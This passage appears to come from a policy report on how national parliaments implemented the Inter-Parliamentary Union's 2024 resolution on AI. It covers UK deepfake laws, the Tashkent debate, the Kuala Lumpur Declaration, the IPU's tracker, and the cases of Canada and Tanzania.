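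In other respects Parliament went further than paragraph 10. Section 138 also makes it an offence to request an image, even if nobody creates it and wherever the person asked is. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply tools for generating intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Makers and suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent.

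The UK only partly meets the paragraph's provisions on hate speech. Section 19 of the *Public Order Act 1986* covers people who publish or distribute threatening, abusive or insulting written material, if they intend to stir up racial hatred or are likely to do so. "Written material" includes any visible representation, so an AI-generated image can qualify. The College of Policing's *Inciting hatred* (2020) lists specific offences of inciting hatred based on race, religion and sexual orientation, but none based on sex. AI-generated content that stirs up hatred of women could therefore fall outside these offences, even though the paragraph is particularly concerned with harm to women.

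The fourth request concerns incitement to violence. UK law has general offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which presumably cover many calls to violence against women, whether or not AI produced them. These offences were not written for AI, but paragraph 10 does not require a new law.

The UK therefore meets the requests on intimate deepfakes in England and Wales, and at least part of the rest. Judging whether its laws "prevent" anything would require evidence on prosecutions and on how many images still circulate. A minister must review the reasonable-excuse defence and publish the results by early February 2028. The IPU now recommends stricter laws that cover possession, which section 138 does not.

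There is no evidence that the resolution led to the UK offence. BGIPU, the IPU's British group, reported the resolution's adoption, so members could have known about it. The second reading of Baroness Charlotte Owen's bill on the subject also came after the resolution, on 13 December 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill* (2024). But the House of Lords had discussed "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images, eight months before the resolution.

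In the IPU's *Parliamentary action on non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), Owen said she introduced the bill because of the scale and speed of the abuse, and that survivors, charities and helplines had helped identify gaps in the law. She did not mention the resolution, even though the IPU was interviewing her. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, in *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026), credited months of campaigning and said the law finally took effect after a scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. The IPU does explicitly present its own webinar, *Tackling AI-generated sexualized deepfakes*, as part of its follow-up to the resolution.

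The UK case also shows that the IPU's tracker can omit laws that parliaments have passed. As of May 2026, its UK entry mentioned a debate on sexual deepfakes but not the offence that took effect a month after that debate.

### Flexibility and easy compliance

The best argument for the resolution's general wording is that parliaments work in very different legal systems. Japan's 2025 law lets the government investigate the misuse of AI, name companies and recommend corrections. Jamaica's House of Representatives passed a bill on intimate images that does not mention AI, because its members expected technology-neutral wording to cover deepfakes. In Mexico, members of the federal Congress proposed asking the 32 states to amend their laws on AI-facilitated sexual offences. If the IPU had prescribed one type of statute or regulator, some of these approaches would have seemed to fall short.

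The committee that drafted the resolution has since endorsed this flexibility. Its April 2026 motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence*, asks parliaments to identify urgent areas for action "in line with national priorities" and sets no reporting duty.

The same freedom lets almost any parliament claim compliance. One debate could count towards paragraph 13, and one training day could count towards paragraphs 14 and 17. Old laws can count too, as the UK's 1986 Act does for paragraph 10. A parliament could also define its national priorities to match its existing work.

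Flexible wording is much easier to defend in paragraph 4 than in paragraph 18. Countries can regulate AI responsibly through one general law or several narrow ones, so paragraph 4 should allow for both. Under paragraph 18, a government that uses AI to monitor its political opponents and one that forbids the practice can both say that they allow no "unwarranted" surveillance, and differences between legal systems don't justify accepting both claims.

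## How the resolution was received and what has been done with it

Most early accounts of the resolution came from people connected with the IPU. BGIPU reported its adoption, and a Canadian news release put attendance at 135 parliaments and over 650 parliamentarians. The IPU's official results give lower figures, 129 and 631. Counting the eight associate members that attended would bring the 129 to 137, so they do not explain the difference. The 129 include delegations from Afghanistan and Myanmar, which attended as observers and had no vote.

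An Indian report described Sasmit Patra, a member of India's parliament, as a co-drafter of the resolution, but the IPU names only Rempel Garner and Lugangira as co-Rapporteurs. The mistake may have arisen because delegates at the same Assembly approved Patra as third co-Rapporteur of the committee's next resolution, on illegal international adoption. India did propose amendments to the AI text, so Patra may have influenced it that way.

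Independent comment is hard to find. The most detailed outside reactions came from two experts the IPU invited to its own follow-up debate in April 2025 (IPU, 2025). P. Chetty of Research ICT Africa called the resolution a landmark commitment, but warned that universal principles for ethical AI could hide the inequalities behind technological harms. A. Saebi of the Centre for AI and Digital Policy said the resolution built on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, although the committee had kept the convention's name out of the text.

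### Guidelines and use cases

The IPU's first practical material covered parliaments' own use of AI. By March 2025 the IPU had published guidelines for AI in parliaments and a set of use cases, according to its *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025). Parliaments wrote the use cases about their own projects, and the IPU shares them so that other parliaments can plan and measure similar projects.

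Andy Williamson, a researcher at the IPU's Centre for Innovation in Parliament, summarized the approach for the committee, saying that parliaments should start with low-risk uses, keep people in charge of significant decisions, use only approved tools and train their staff. He mentioned one parliament where most members said they did not use AI, although its web traffic showed otherwise. They had not realized that some of their tools were AI.

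*How parliaments can harness the benefits of AI democratically* cites the use cases. It comes from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which published its own guidelines in 2024. A parliament that follows the IPU's guidelines may still have done little to implement the resolution, which mainly concerns laws, oversight and public policy. The guidelines relate most closely to the training in paragraphs 14 and 17 of the resolution.

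### The Tashkent debate

The committee returned to the resolution on 8 April 2025, at the 150th Assembly in Tashkent, Uzbekistan. The first part of the debate was meant to cover parliamentary action since October 2024, but several delegates described older measures. R. Alyahya of Saudi Arabia cited laws from 2007, and B.K. Medhi of India cited a technology programme from 2018.

Other speakers reported more recent developments. Türkiye had passed a cybersecurity law in March, and its parliamentary commission on AI was preparing a report. Sri Lanka was amending its Online Safety Act. Cambodia was introducing a programme to teach members of parliament about AI and data protection. All of this fits the resolution, but the speakers did not say the resolution had prompted it.

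Two delegates did make a direct connection:

- S. Ouedraogo of Burkina Faso said that the resolution had sparked a debate in his parliament. The IPU tracker supports part of this account, since it records questions about AI in a plenary session in March 2025. He also expected a digital economy law covering AI later that year. In May 2026 the tracker still described a digital bill as about to reach parliament, although that entry may be out of date.
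- L. Reynolds of Australia said that she had launched an inquiry into AI in government agencies, and that it had implemented many of the resolution's principles. She presented it as a response to a gap she had noticed since the previous Assembly. But the IPU dates the start of the inquiry to September 2024, a month before the resolution, so the adopted text cannot have prompted it. It could have influenced the final report of February 2025, which recommended a parliamentary oversight committee for AI.

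Burkina Faso is therefore the better example of direct influence, though the evidence is one delegate's account of his own parliament.

Speakers in the debate also raised problems that the resolution barely covers. P.A. Aguirre of Ecuador said that someone had made sexist deepfakes of a presidential candidate, and that the electoral council lacked the money and technology to stop them spreading. S. Al Sheibani of Oman said she found ChatGPT and DeepSeek very useful for reviewing laws, but was not sure whether parliaments legally allowed this.

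Lugangira wanted AI on the agenda of every Assembly and every sitting of the committee, but this did not happen. The agenda in the summary records of the October 2025 Assembly (IPU, 2025) shows no AI debate in the committee, which spent its time on the resolution about illegal adoption. Delegates in Tashkent had also agreed, without objection, to a Cambodian proposal for a committee statement on digital governance. The closest thing to that statement was the motion of April 2026, a year later.

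### The Kuala Lumpur Declaration

The IPU's largest follow-up event was a conference in Kuala Lumpur on 28–30 November 2025, which it organized with the Malaysian parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) and the United Nations Development Programme. Participants adopted a declaration with 13 recommendations, which they explicitly based on the resolution. The IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) refers to more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries, about half as many countries as attended the October 2024 Assembly. The IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) gives a similar total but includes experts.

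The table compares the recommendations with the closest paragraphs of the resolution. The matches are approximate.

| Recommendations | Subject | Closest paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 6 | Parliament's readiness, training, sources of expertise and oversight bodies | 14, 17 |
| 2 | Rules for AI in political life, including election campaigns | 7, for gender-based violence only |
| 3 | National dialogues and public education | 13, 16 |
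| 7 | Assessment of existing laws | 6 |
| 8 | Scrutiny of national AI strategies | None |
| 9 | Inquiries into gender bias and equity | 9 |
| 10, 12 | International dialogues and exchanges between parliaments | 1, 3, 14 |
| 11, 13 | AI use within parliaments, and a shared AI platform for them | None |

Recommendation 2 covers elections, the resolution's most obvious gap. Under it, parliaments would bring political parties together to agree on rules or codes of conduct, with regulation "where appropriate". A parliament could show it had done this by publishing a code and a list of the parties that signed it.

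In other respects the declaration is less demanding than the resolution. In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the IPU asks parliaments to "adopt or maintain" strong legal frameworks. A parliament could follow all 13 of the declaration's recommendations without passing an AI law, because most of them concern its own skills, inquiries and procedures. The participants also wanted governments and companies to agree on "red lines" for AI, but did not specify any.

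Unlike the resolution, the declaration has deadlines. Parliaments were to send a progress update by 1 June 2026, and the organizers were to publish a status report by 1 August. That report would be the most useful single source on implementation, but it has not been found. The IPU page on AI did not list it among the latest publications in mid-November 2026, though that list is short and the organizers may have published the report elsewhere.

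Coverage of the conference again came largely from participants. BGIPU's *At joint IPU/CPA/UNDP Conference in Malaysia global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) opens almost identically to the IPU's release. *Shura Council takes part in Kuala Lumpur parliamentary conference*, in Qatar's Gulf Times, named the two members who represented the country.

### The motion of 18 April 2026

The committee held its second follow-up debate at the 152nd Assembly in Istanbul. Ten delegations, including Australia and South Africa, gave brief national updates (IPU, 2026). Delegates then focused on AI-generated intimate images made without consent. M. Disoski of Austria described receiving deepfake images of herself after a television appearance and said that enforcement had to begin with a clear legal definition. M. Guerra Castillo of Mexico presented the Olimpia Law on digital violence, which legislators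 had extended in 2024 to cover sexual deepfakes.

The committee ended by adopting a motion by acclamation. The IPU text contains four requests to parliaments: to take steps to implement the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, choose members and staff for exchanges on AI, take part in international processes, and build their own capacity. The request to take part in international processes goes beyond paragraph 24 of the resolution, which is addressed only to the IPU.

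The motion has less authority than the resolution because the committee adopted it and the Assembly only noted the committee's report. The committee also missed a chance to support the 1 June deadline. M. Cederfelt of Sweden reminded members of the deadline during the debate, but the motion does not mention it.

In its motion, the committee welcomed a January 2026 statement on AI and children's rights "by more than 50 international organizations", but its own report gives 14 signatories, including the IPU. BGIPU (2026) reported that the IPU had joined "a dozen" others, which is close to the lower figure. More organizations may have endorsed the statement later.

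### Do 60 parliaments count as evidence?

The committee also noted that more than 60 parliaments had "taken significant action on AI" by early 2026. It gave no source, but the figure probably comes from the IPU's tracker. Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI*, which announces an IPU event that would draw on the tracker, gives the same number. The tracker's total was 57 countries when the IPU reported on Kuala Lumpur, 67 in its update of 25 April 2026 and 68 a month later.

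The number is therefore plausible, but "significant" is the committee's own description. The IPU counts legislative reviews, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions, so a country can qualify without passing anything. Guatemala's entry, for example, consists of pending bills and a discussion forum.

The 30 entries from Algeria to Japan include seven countries where parliament finished passing a law related to AI after October 2024: Chile, Colombia, Cyprus, El Salvador, Estonia, Italy and Japan. Of these, only El Salvador, Italy and Japan passed general AI laws. Estonia's, for instance, is a product safety law that requires manufacturers to assess risks when their products use AI. Many of the other entries describe bills, hearings and seminars, and some of the work predates the resolution. Germany's parliamentary inquiry on AI ran from 2018 to 2020, and Israel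 created its AI subcommittee in 2023.

None of the 30 entries in the tracker mentions the IPU resolution. The IPU does name other influences, above all the EU AI Act, which it says shaped legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. Italy's law includes measures to implement that Act, and Brazil's main AI bill takes it as a model. Ecuador's legislators drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A parliament could have used the resolution without telling the IPU, but the tracker does not show that the resolution caused any of the AI activity it records.

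A rise in the number of countries on the IPU's list can reflect late reporting as well as new work. Cyprus, for example, adopted a law on deepfakes in March 2026, but the IPU added it to the list only in May.

### Reports from parliaments

The IPU's accountability segments, in which delegations tell the Assembly how they have carried out its decisions, should be a better source. So far they have added little on AI. In Tashkent, IPU official Anda Filip reported that 80% of the parliaments surveyed in 2024 had replied, the highest rate yet. None of the good practices she listed concerned AI, but the resolution was only adopted late in 2024.

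The response rate for 2025 was 76%. The accountability segment in Istanbul in April 2026 was a fairer test because parliaments had 18 months to act before it. The IPU devoted it to youth participation, human rights and climate change, so AI was not a separate topic. Even Canada used its turn to describe how it involves young people in parliamentary work.

There is more direct evidence that Kenya's delegation brought the follow-up back to its parliament. The Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference*, addressed to the Speaker, covers the Kuala Lumpur sessions and includes the declaration and a separate set of recommendations by the Kenyan delegation. The IPU expects this kind of reporting after an Assembly, although this report concerns the conference. The next step would be for a committee or minister to act on the recommendations.

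### Later in 2026

In July the IPU co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. This is reasonable evidence that it was working on paragraph 24, even though the committee had removed the Dialogue's name from that paragraph. The IPU (2026) described the week as bringing parliaments into the heart of global AI talks. That description is generous, since a side event does not by itself give parliaments a formal role.

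The IPU also presented national examples at the event. Jordan tracks progress against its AI strategy, and Romania has proposed a parliamentary AI committee. The proposal fits paragraph 14, most of which Romania's delegation had supplied. CPA (2026) linked the week's discussions to the Kuala Lumpur Declaration and quoted Filip, by then the IPU's Secretary General, on the growing importance of parliamentary oversight.

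By mid-November the IPU had published a guide to protecting children's rights and a brief on extreme risks from AI, a subject the co-Rapporteurs had left out of their draft. The IPU also planned a parliamentary session at a UN youth meeting in Heidelberg on 8 December.

### Canada and Tanzania

Canada's attempt at a general AI law failed soon after the resolution, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament in January 2025. The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, and it would have set safety and human rights standards for high-impact systems. The IPU's entry on the bill was out of date in May 2026, as it still described the bill as under discussion.

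Parliamentary work on AI has continued. A House of Commons committee began examining the challenges of AI and its regulation in the second half of 2025 and questioned the minister responsible for AI in February 2026.

Rempel Garner opened the Istanbul debate in April 2026. She said the most advanced models could now reason, correct themselves and operate as semi-autonomous agents, and she listed threats to elections among the risks. In her view, industry still dominated the discussion of regulation, and parliaments had a responsibility to keep pace.

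She also described Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, which was meant to close a gap in Canadian law. Existing offences on sharing intimate images without consent did not cover images generated by AI, so by her account Canada still fell short of paragraph 10 eighteen months after the resolution. She added that criminal penalties would not be enough without rapid removal of images and support for victims.

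Lugangira made her main later statement in Tashkent. She argued that AI companies comply with rules in the Global North, where most of them are based, but face no similar regulation in the Global South. She wanted the IPU to explore global minimum standards, and cited mining as an industry that already had them. She also said that parliamentarians could not keep promoting AI as a national priority without a clear policy and legislative framework.

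Her recorded remarks cover African strategies and the EU AI Act, but not any Tanzanian AI law or bill. Tanzania attended the Istanbul Assembly a year later but was not among the ten delegations that gave updates. The IPU's records of the two debates do not show whether Tanzania's parliament has acted on the resolution it helped propose.
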